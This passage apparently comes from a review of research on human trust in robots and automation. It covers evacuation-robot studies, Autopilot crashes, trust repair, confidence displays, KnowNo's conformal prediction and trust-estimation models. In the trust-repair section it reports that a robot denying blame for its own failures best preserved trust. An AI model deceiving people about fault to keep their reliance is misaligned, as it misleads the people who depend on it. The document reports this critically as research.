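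The evidence on humanlike form is mixed. In the virtual emergencies, a humanlike form raised the rate at which people followed robots by at least 20 percentage points, but it had only a small effect in the drone study. People in that study reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 68.9 per cent with a boxy machine that talked in the same way, and 65.1 per cent with the same machine when it gave its verdicts as text. Conversation seems to have mattered more than looking human. Whether the humanlike robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference in the first experiment.

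Holbrook and colleagues propose that people judge how well a robot's features suit its task. A camera on a box looks suited to classifying images, while a humanlike body may seem better suited to leading someone out of a building. This idea could reconcile their two sets of results, but they proposed it before the virtual-emergency results appeared in the press, and nobody has tested it by giving the same robots both tasks. The Georgia Tech robot looked like a machine with pointing arms, and everyone in the main experiment followed it, so a robot does not need a humanlike body for people to follow it.

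### Trusting the university

Participants in a university experiment have good reason to think that nobody will let them get hurt in a fire, because ethics boards review such studies and researchers who injured a volunteer would be in serious trouble. If participants were relying on the university for their safety, following the robot may have been reasonable. Robinette and colleagues themselves suggested that participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports.

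A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fire is real, and that the robot is as likely to be wrong as right. Taking the wrong route in a real fire would be as bad for her as losing 10,000 minutes, and spoiling the experiment by walking out would be as bad as losing 10. She is sure the way she came in is safe. Her expected loss is 5 minutes if she follows the robot (0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000) and about 10 if she leaves the way she came in. Even if she knew the robot was wrong, following it would be about as bad as leaving. But if she knew the fire was real, her expected loss from following the robot would be 5,000 minutes.

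A participant who reasoned like this would follow a bad guide almost as readily as a good one, as participants did in the main experiment. The robot's mistakes made no difference, which seems the most alarming result but is also what we would expect if people were trusting the university.

Another of Schneier's readers argued that the robot was labelled as an emergency guide, so its performance on the way to a conference room was a poor test of its main job. Participants might also have assumed it had information about the fire that they lacked. There was smoke in the hallway, and a robot connected to the building's sensors could have detected that the front entrance was blocked. Outside experiments, by contrast, people often head for a familiar entrance when a closer exit would be safer, so a good guide robot could save lives. However, these defences apply poorly to the dark room, where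 participants could see that the robot's directions made little sense.

The virtual-reality procedure addresses part of the objection. Participants practised leaving the robot and were told they could use any exit, so they had little reason to feel obliged to follow it. The robot also told them that its software was separate from the program that controlled events, which should have made them less likely to think it was guiding them through a script. Participants whose robot had switched off ran or hid, so they did not simply treat the emergency as a joke.

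But participants in virtual reality knew with even more certainty than those in the mock fire that they were safe. They may run from a virtual fire when alone because it is the obvious thing to do, but follow a guide out of curiosity about where it leads. In 2023 the researchers were adding suits that stimulate the wearer's nerves and muscles, so that a simulated injury would hurt. Pain would give participants a reason to avoid the simulated danger, although they would still expect the researchers to protect them from serious injury.

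*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical evacuation study in virtual reality and found that people chose similar exits, took a similar amount of time and reported similar trust. This supports using virtual reality in place of artificial smoke, but it doesn't settle why people followed the robot, because in both experiments they could rely on the university to protect them.

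In the drone study, the participants themselves were never in danger, and follow-up interviews suggested that they wanted to get the answers right. The objection here is instead that the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner that would help, and most people would not expect scientists to supply a helper that guessed at random. The visitors in Salem and colleagues' study could also assume that whoever had set up the house did not mind about the plant.

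The objection applies least to Booth and colleagues' study, because the passers-by had not signed up for an experiment and no researcher had told them to cooperate. Some may have assumed that the robot had permission to be on the university campus, but nobody had assured them that opening the door was safe. The groups were small, though, and the request was an ordinary favour. The study shows that strangers will let an unfamiliar robot through a locked door, but it does not show that they would follow one into a fire.

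Even if the objection is right, the behaviour could be dangerous outside an experiment. An office worker who meets a guide robot in a real fire may assume that the building's owner has tested it, just as the students may have assumed that the university was looking after them. Relying on the robot would be reasonable given what she knows, but if the owner had never tested it in smoke, she could die, and most of the blame would belong to the owner.

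### Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

Drivers on public roads lack the protection that a university gives people in its experiments. Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance from other traffic, but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Unlike robotaxis, these systems put the driver in the position Bainbridge described, watching a machine that rarely needs help.

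In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla for checking drivers' attention by measuring whether they applied force to the steering wheel.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reached a similar view after examining 956 reported crashes. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. It described a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It also found that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were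 too weak for a system that could operate in so many conditions. At least 13 of the crashes it studied were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse by drivers.

These findings show that overreliance on automation contributes to deaths outside the laboratory, but not how common it is, because investigators study crashes and not the trips that inattentive drivers complete safely. Some drivers, like the bored nurse, may also stop paying attention because they find watching tedious, not because they trust the automation too much.

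Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and other controls on the use of Autopilot. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because Teslas had crashed after receiving the update.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. A jury later considered how to divide the blame in the Benavides case. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

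In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal.

By dividing responsibility between the driver and Tesla, the jury treated overreliance as something a driver does and a manufacturer can encourage. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla's marketing, including the name "Autopilot", led drivers to expect too much. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name was misleading. The idea that marketing can raise drivers' expectations fits Muir and Moray's finding that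 people can have faith in automation before seeing much of its performance.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. In January 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on highways, after cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night in two fatal crashes. BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, but a driver can face the road without noticing a stopped car in the dark.

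NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive on city streets but still needs a driver's attention. One investigation, opened in October 2024 and moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026, concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another, covering about 2.9 million cars, began in October 2025 after reports that the system had driven through red lights or into the wrong lane. Investigators are examining whether the system gave drivers any warning and enough time to step in. If it didn't, even a driver who didn't trust the car too much could have failed to prevent a crash.

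## How errors, apologies and signals of confidence change trust

All 13 students who watched Georgia Tech's guide robot get lost still followed it during a mock fire. Other people make the opposite mistake and stop using a machine after they see it err, even though it does better than the person who replaces it.

### Giving up on a machine after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this behaviour in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Their participants chose to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person, about matters such as how well business students would do. The model was more accurate, but participants who had watched it make forecasts, and make errors, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

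People do not seem to start out biased against machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), research for the US Air Force, compared how people react when a human or robot partner lets them down through a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity. Robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than people did, and failures of ability reduced it most. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's error surprises them more. Alarcon found some support for this, because the expectation predicted how ratings of a partner's benevolence changed after a failure, though an effect on ratings of ability might have seemed more likely.

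How much trust people should lose after an error depends on the robot's earlier record. Suppose a hospital delivery robot makes 400 trips without an error and then brings the wrong box. By Laplace's rule, the best guess for its error rate rises from 1 in 402 to 2 in 403, or from about 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. If porters bring the wrong box on 1 per cent of trips, a ward that goes back to using porters will get more wrong boxes. The same error after only 20 trips would raise the estimate from 4.5 to 8.7 per cent, so people have reason to lose more trust over an early error than a late one.

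Desai and colleagues studied the timing of errors in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013). Participants guided a robot along a course, chose how much of the driving to leave to it, and reported changes in their trust as they went. When the robot became unreliable early in a run, they lost trust, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not detect the loss. Trust was also slow to follow changes in the robot's performance.

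### An expressive robot that starts to make mistakes

Some designers hope a friendly manner will protect a robot's reputation when it makes mistakes. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot.

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a study in which fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden person controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. For the other half, it spoke the same script but stayed still.

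Each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticisms and could change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

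The researchers asked about trust after each session and counted how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, and recorded activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor.

When Pepper began to make mistakes, participants trusted it less, and its influence on their decisions fell by more than half. With the expressive robot, activity also rose in two brain regions, one that helps people notice broken expectations and another that helps them work out what someone else intends. Participants whose two regions worked more closely together had higher oxytocin. Those with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less took less of its advice. This chain did not appear with the motionless robot. The researchers conclude that people treated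 the expressive robot's mistakes as bad manners and the motionless robot's as glitches, and that oxytocin was a sign of wariness rather than affection.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot, but Drexel University reports a sharp fall for both versions. Four of the researchers write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness instead changed how participants' brains reacted. The finding that errors reduced trust in both robots is therefore better supported than the claim that expressiveness made the loss worse.

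The evidence for a chain from brain to behaviour is weaker still because it comes from exploratory correlations. Three saliva samples in two and a half hours also cannot show what happened at the moment of an interruption. The errors came last, when participants may have been tired, although the researchers report that further analyses with a different order gave slight support to the same pattern. The participants were all young men, they met only one design of robot, and the sensor could not reach deeper parts of the brain. Ayaz holds a minor share in the company that makes the sensors.

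Participants risked nothing in these tasks, and a preference for one painting over another can't be wrong. They stopped taking Pepper's advice when its reasons became illogical, which was a sensible response to a robot that had got worse. Good calibration requires this response, so it doesn't count as undertrust.

Before the Pepper study, one of its researchers, de Visser, had worked with Peeters and colleagues on *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2019). The paper proposed that people and robots build up goodwill, which it calls relationship equity, and that enough goodwill limits the damage from later failures. Two pleasant sessions with an expressive Pepper did not protect the robot in this way, but the theory concerns teams that work together for months or years, so the study is a weak test of it.

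### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

A robot that has made a mistake can apologise, deny that the mistake was its own, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Esterwood and Robert compared all four in *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), in which participants worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. None fully restored participants' view of the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

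In a simulated evacuation with 319 participants, Robinette, Howard and Wagner found that a robot could repair trust with an apology or a promise when it next asked people to follow it, but not straight after its mistake (*Timing is key for robot trust repair*, 2015).

Denial did much better in an online experiment by Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. Participants imagined working in a hospital, where they counted medicines and decided whether to send a robot on each delivery or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of the deliveries it made alone. When it failed, it gave one of four kinds of message:

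- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a member of staff had cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, such as that the room information it had received was wrong

The researchers used a statistical model to infer from participants' choices whether their trust was high or low at each point. The table gives the model's estimates of how trust changed after each event.

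| | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, but it never restored trust once lost. Long explanations sometimes restored it, though a single successful delivery was twice as likely to do so.

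These estimates come from only 16 people, who made 60 decisions each. Even if they had sent the robot every time, it would have failed only about 240 times, or about 60 for each kind of message. That is too few to distinguish denial from a short explanation, although the gap between denial and apology is harder to attribute to chance. The robot also gave a message every time it failed, so we can't tell whether denial protected trust better than silence would have.

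The two studies probably got different results for denial partly because a denial works best when the listener cannot check it. Participants in the delivery study could not find out whether the robot really had received the wrong room number. That study may also have underestimated the effect of promises. Each delivery came from a robot with a new name, so participants would not meet a robot again after it promised to do better.

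People's reactions to each other suggest that the kind of failure matters too. *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that an apology repaired trust better when someone had seemed incompetent, while a denial worked better when someone had seemed dishonest. By that rule, a robot that delivers to the wrong room should apologise, but the delivery study found the opposite.

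In the laboratory study *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people did two building tasks with a four-legged robot. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks in a store in the other. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task. For example, if a person's trust score had fallen from 80 to 50, the apology in the fetching task would have brought it back to about 63.

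Most of the recovery in trust came from questions about how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence only partly recovered. This is a fairly sensible response, because an apology shows that a robot can communicate but is not evidence that it can count. The total score, on a version of Schaefer's scale, does not show this difference.

### When repair makes trust more accurate

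De Visser and colleagues treat trust repair as a remedy for undertrust. For overtrust they recommend "trust dampening", in which a robot tries to lower a person's trust. An apology that restores more trust is therefore not always better. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of its tasks, and a nurse who expected 95 per cent sees it fail and now expects 80. An apology that raises her expectation to 90 per cent makes it accurate, but one that raises it to 95 makes her overtrust the robot again.

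The delivery study shows how repairing trust can do harm. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 whenever they steered it themselves. The robot succeeded alone 75 per cent of the time, so sending it alone earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). Over 60 deliveries, someone who always sent it alone could expect 750 points, compared with 1,800 for always steering. Sending it alone would have been the better choice only if it had succeeded more than about 87 per cent of the time.

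When participants' trust was high, they sent the robot on all of the simple deliveries and 91 per cent of the complicated ones. When trust was low, they sent it on about half. So the message that best preserved trust also did the most to keep participants relying on the robot, although they would have scored higher by steering. The points did not account for the effort of steering, but the researchers had told participants to maximise their score. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people about whose fault a failure was. Even a truthful denial, though, would have kept participants relying on the robot too much.

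A message improves calibration only if the listener can learn something from it about the robot's future performance. If a robot apologises after every failure, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, the listener learns nothing from the apology. Suppose a technician reports a repair in 90 per cent of cases where the fault is gone and in 10 per cent of cases where it is not. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that the fault was gone should be 90 per cent sure after reading that it was repaired. The long explanation about the smudged camera could help in this way if it is true and somebody did clean the lens.

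People in Esterwood and Robert's study did not fully regain their trust after repeated failures, and this may likewise be good judgement. Trying to repair trust is most justified in cases like the robot that made one error in 401 trips. In such cases, the most useful thing to give ward staff is the robot's record, along with the porters'.

Robots can gain unearned trust without making an error. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. One version offered encouragement and help when it inferred that a person was frustrated, and the other mostly answered questions. People trusted the encouraging version more, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how accurately they solved the puzzles. The sample was small and people were not assigned to groups fully at random,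 so the encouragement may have improved accuracy without the study detecting it.

### Warnings, confidence displays and prompts

A robot can also lower expectations before it fails. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Gracefully mitigating breakdowns in robotic services*, an online study in which 317 people read about a robot that brought someone the wrong drink. People judged the robot less harshly if it had warned that the task might be difficult.

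A general warning corrects only how much a person trusts a robot on average. For example, a robot might seldom fail in clear corridors but often fail in crowded ones. If it tells a nurse only that it sometimes fails, she may stop using it in both. Warning her specifically about crowded corridors would let her keep using it in clear ones.

Showing people how a machine's confidence changes can help them more than telling them only its overall reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flying instructors an aid that advised them how to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw how confident it was at each moment. The pilots who saw its confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a decision when they should have.

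A machine can show people that it is uncertain without losing their trust. Huang and Li (2024), in *Trust dampening and trust promoting*, review methods for lowering trust that is too high and raising trust that is too low. They classify a 2013 driving-simulator study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath as dampening. In that study, a symbol appeared when the car's automation was unsure. Drivers who saw the symbol kept a greater safety margin when the automation failed, yet they rated their trust in it higher than drivers who did not see the symbol. Displays can also change people's behaviour without changing their trust. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, information about the robot's confidence changed how people divided the driving, independently of how much they trusted it.

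De Visser and colleagues propose another approach, in which a robot estimates what a person believes about its abilities and steps in when the belief seems mistaken. For example, when a nurse sends the delivery robot out at night without allowing extra time, its screen could remind her that one night delivery in five is late. Such prompts would have to be rare, or staff would learn to dismiss them as they dismiss false alarms.

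*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept a computer's advice, such as having them decide for themselves first. These reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

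### Motion that shows what a robot cannot do

When a robot arm reaches for a heavy cup and stops, a bystander can't easily tell why. The arm might be too weak to lift the cup, or its software might have crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) devised a way for the robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't.

Their method applies when the robot's hand has reached a point beyond which it cannot move. A computer then searches for a movement of the rest of the robot that keeps the hand where it is and minimises

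mismatch + (1/λ) × jerkiness

Mismatch measures how far the elbow, shoulder and base depart from the movement the hand would have made if it could. Jerkiness is the sum of the squared changes in the robot's posture from one moment to the next, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. As a result, the robot grips the heavy cup and heaves its elbow upwards, and when a shelf will not budge, the whole robot leans forward.

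Kwon and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of copying the posture the robot would have reached if it had succeeded, but this made the elbow go down when the robot was supposed to be lifting. They found that people understood the movement better when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned more slowly and did this three times.

In the main test, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeat the action that failed. When people ranked four possible goals, 95 per cent of the first group put the right one at the top, compared with 60 per cent of the second. The new movements also helped people identify why the robot had failed.

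People also rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although it failed at the same tasks. They may have been right to value a robot whose failures they could understand. But calibration would require people to become better at predicting what else the robot could do, and Kwon and colleagues did not test this.

The method covers few kinds of failure. For example, it cannot show that a robot has failed to see a cup or to work out how to grasp it. It also works only if the robot detects that it is failing, and many of the worst errors come from robots that are confident and wrong.

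### Robots that ask for help when unsure

Some robots use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to turn spoken instructions into plans. These models often give wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave. If the robot guesses, it might pick the metal one and start a fire, but a robot that asked about everything would be of little use.

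Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single best guess with a set of guesses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Before the robot starts work, its developers calibrate it:

1. They collect example situations and record the right action in each.
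2. In each situation, the language model proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model gives each letter a probability. Using letters avoids a bias against actions that take more words to describe.
4. The developers score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model did badly.
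5. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off. With 99 examples and a target of 85 per cent, the cut-off is the 85th lowest score.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.75. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 25 per cent. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55 per cent and the metal bowl 35 per cent, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If it gives the plastic bowl 90 per cent and everything else less than 25 per cent, the robot goes ahead without asking.

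The method works because the new situation comes from the same source as the examples. If all 100 situations are equally typical, the score of the right action in the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore at least an 85 per cent chance that the score is no higher than the cut-off and the robot keeps the right action. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but with a worse model the cut-off rises and the robot asks more often.

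That guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the developers might have collected, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky set could miss the target. KnowNo therefore uses a stricter cut-off, which gives 99 per cent confidence that the robot will meet the target with the examples they did collect. With 400 examples and a target of 85 per cent, this means calibrating the robot for about 89 per cent.

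For a plan with several steps, the developers score each example by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. If that probability clears the threshold, the right action clears it at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75 per cent, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent.

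| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, never asking | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking for help made both robots much more successful, but they asked often. The sorting robot needed help at least once in 92 per cent of its trials. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked for help even more often, at 72 per cent of steps.

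The kitchen robot chose the right plan often enough to meet its target, but it completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because it could not always carry out its plans. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans, that the description of the scene given to the model is correct, that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot works in situations like the ones in its examples. If people gave the wrong answer to one question in ten, they could spoil nearly 7 in every 100 of the kitchen robot's tasks. If a robot is calibrated in one kitchen, the guarantee does not hold in another where people keep different things on the counter.

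Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all situations. A robot that chose correctly in 95 per cent of easy situations and 45 per cent of hard ones would meet a target of 85 per cent if four situations in five were easy.

People also cannot assume that the robot is right when it doesn't ask for help. The kitchen robot had the wrong plan in 13 per cent of tasks and went ahead without asking in 33 per cent. If all the wrong plans were among those, it would have been wrong in 39 per cent of the tasks in which it did not ask. The true figure may be much lower, because the person can stop the robot when none of its options is right. But a nurse who assumes that a robot will always ask when it needs to may trust it too much when it is most confident. Ren and colleagues measured how well the robots performed, but not how much people trusted them.

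Later systems try to relax these assumptions or reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) retrain the language model. During training, they penalise it when a wrong action clears the threshold along with the right one, since the robot would then have to ask for help. They do not apply this penalty when the right action doesn't clear it, so the model learns to score the right action highly enough before it learns to rule out wrong ones. They then calibrate the retrained model in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee. In tests on simulated planning tasks, robots using this model asked for help less often than robots using models trained by other methods.

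Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then judges which results fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot makes it. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to show it what to do and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, the robot did 30 per cent better than earlier methods without calibration. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that must choose which way to go at each step as they search unfamiliar buildings for an object.

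These systems still need a person who gives good answers. When a robot asks a tired nurse, for the thirtieth time that shift, which of two boxes she meant, she may pick either one just to end the questioning.

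## How robots estimate how much people trust them

A robot could better choose when to warn people about its limits or ask them for help if it could estimate how much they trust it. Trust is an attitude, so the robot can't observe it directly and has to infer it from what a person does, such as taking over the controls, accepting or rejecting advice, hesitating, or giving a rating when the robot asks for one.

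All of these can have causes other than trust. Suppose that people who trust a delivery robot take over from it in 10 per cent of corridors, and people who distrust it take over in 40 per cent. The robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the person it is working with trusts it. If she takes over in the first corridor, that probability falls to 20 per cent (0.1/(0.1 + 0.4)). If she leaves the robot alone, it rises only to 60 per cent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)). But if a burst pipe has flooded the corridor and anybody would have taken over, her takeover is not evidence about her trust, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

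Hesitation and posture are harder to interpret. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a method that uses people's body language to predict which of a robot's movements they prefer, and treats that preference as a sign of trust. A robot could use these predictions to adjust its speed and distance from someone without asking them. However, the most informative signals varied from person to person, and the researchers had not yet tested the method on a robot that adjusts its behaviour as it works.

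### Counting successes and failures

One of the simplest models, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), predicts trust mainly from the robot's record and makes little use of the person's behavior. Guo and Yang assume that people who watch a robot succeed and fail adjust their trust accordingly. Their model keeps two running totals, *a* and *b*, and estimates trust as *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to *b*. It is called the Beta model because *a* and *b* define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is.

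Suppose a nurse starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, so her estimated trust is 0.60. If a success adds 1 to *a*, a good delivery raises the estimate to 7/11, or 0.64. If a failure adds 3 to *b*, a bad delivery lowers it to 6/13, or 0.46. After that failure, the robot needs five successes in a row to bring the estimate above 0.60, because four would bring it only to 10/17, or 0.59.

Each failure lowers the estimate less as the totals grow. If the robot completes 90 deliveries and fails 10, the nurse's totals reach 96 and 34, and her estimated trust is 0.74. Another failure would lower it by less than 0.02, compared with 0.14 at the start. Guo and Yang chose this model partly because earlier experiments had found that people's trust becomes more stable with experience and that failures usually change it more than successes do.

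The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the robot succeeds at a constant rate *r*, a success is worth *s* and a failure is worth *f*, the estimate approaches

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The nurse's trust in a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would approach 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. It would approach 0.90 only if she gave successes and failures equal weight. If trust of 0.75 means expecting the robot to succeed 75 per cent of the time, she will undertrust it however long she works with it. But trust ratings often don't have such a precise meaning.

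The model uses four numbers for each person: the two starting totals and the weights of a success and a failure. To estimate these, the robot has the person rate their trust after every task in a training session, and combines the ratings with what it knows about earlier users. It updates the four numbers whenever the person gives another rating. Between ratings, only the robot's own successes and failures change its estimate of the person's trust. If a colleague tells the nurse that the robot once brought a patient the wrong drug, the estimate will be too high until she next rates her trust.

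### Updating the estimate every few seconds

Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, presents a model that also takes account of what the person does. OPTIMo, which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek, is designed for a supervisor who watches a robot work and takes over when necessary. It is a Bayesian network, a set of quantities linked by probabilities, so that evidence about one of them changes the estimates of the others. The supervisor's trust is the hidden quantity. In Xu's main tests, OPTIMo divided the range from no trust to complete trust into 300 narrow bands and gave each band a probability. It then updated these probabilities every three seconds, in two steps:

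1. It shifted them towards higher or lower trust, depending on how well the robot had just performed.
2. It reduced the probability of any level of trust that did not fit what the supervisor had just done. This included taking over, pressing a button to report that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rating it between sessions.

OPTIMo also accounts for takeovers unrelated to trust. In Xu's study, a simulated drone followed coastlines and roads, and participants sometimes had to steer it from one to another. The model predicted takeovers at these points, so they had little effect on its estimate of trust.

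Xu fitted the model to each participant separately. For one man, three seconds of good flying raised the estimate of his trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds by 0.0089. A failure lasting 30 seconds would therefore lower his estimated trust by about 9 points out of 100, and the drone would have to fly well for 42 seconds to regain them.

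The fitted model also predicted that he would almost certainly take over from the drone (99.6 per cent) if his trust stayed at the seemingly high level of 0.80, but would hardly ever do so if it stayed at 0.90. A robot that used the same trust threshold for everyone would misjudge people like him.

Takeovers are useful evidence because a robot can fail without detecting it. The drone's performance was measured by whether its software had found a boundary to follow, so following the wrong coastline would count as a success. Xu found that participants' trust ratings were more strongly related to how often they took over than to how often the drone detected a failure.

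But takeovers are an incomplete measure of trust. Participants flew the same routes twice and took over about as often the second time, even though their trust ratings had changed, so a robot that observed only their behaviour would have missed the change.

### Clearing a table in the right order

Neither of these models determines what the robot should do next. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it and uses the estimate to choose its actions. They treated its task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The description lists the possible situations and actions, how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and how good each result is.

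The robot assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part and revises these probabilities after every observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the whole task. An action that gains little immediately can be the best choice if it reveals something useful or leads to a better situation later. In Chen and colleagues' version, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

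The robot's task was to clear three bottles of water, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reached for an object, the person could leave it alone or step in and move the object themselves. The team scored points as follows:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

To get the best expected score, people should let the robot move the glass only if they think the robot is more than 75 per cent likely to succeed. The threshold for the can is 67 per cent, and people lose nothing by letting the robot try a bottle.

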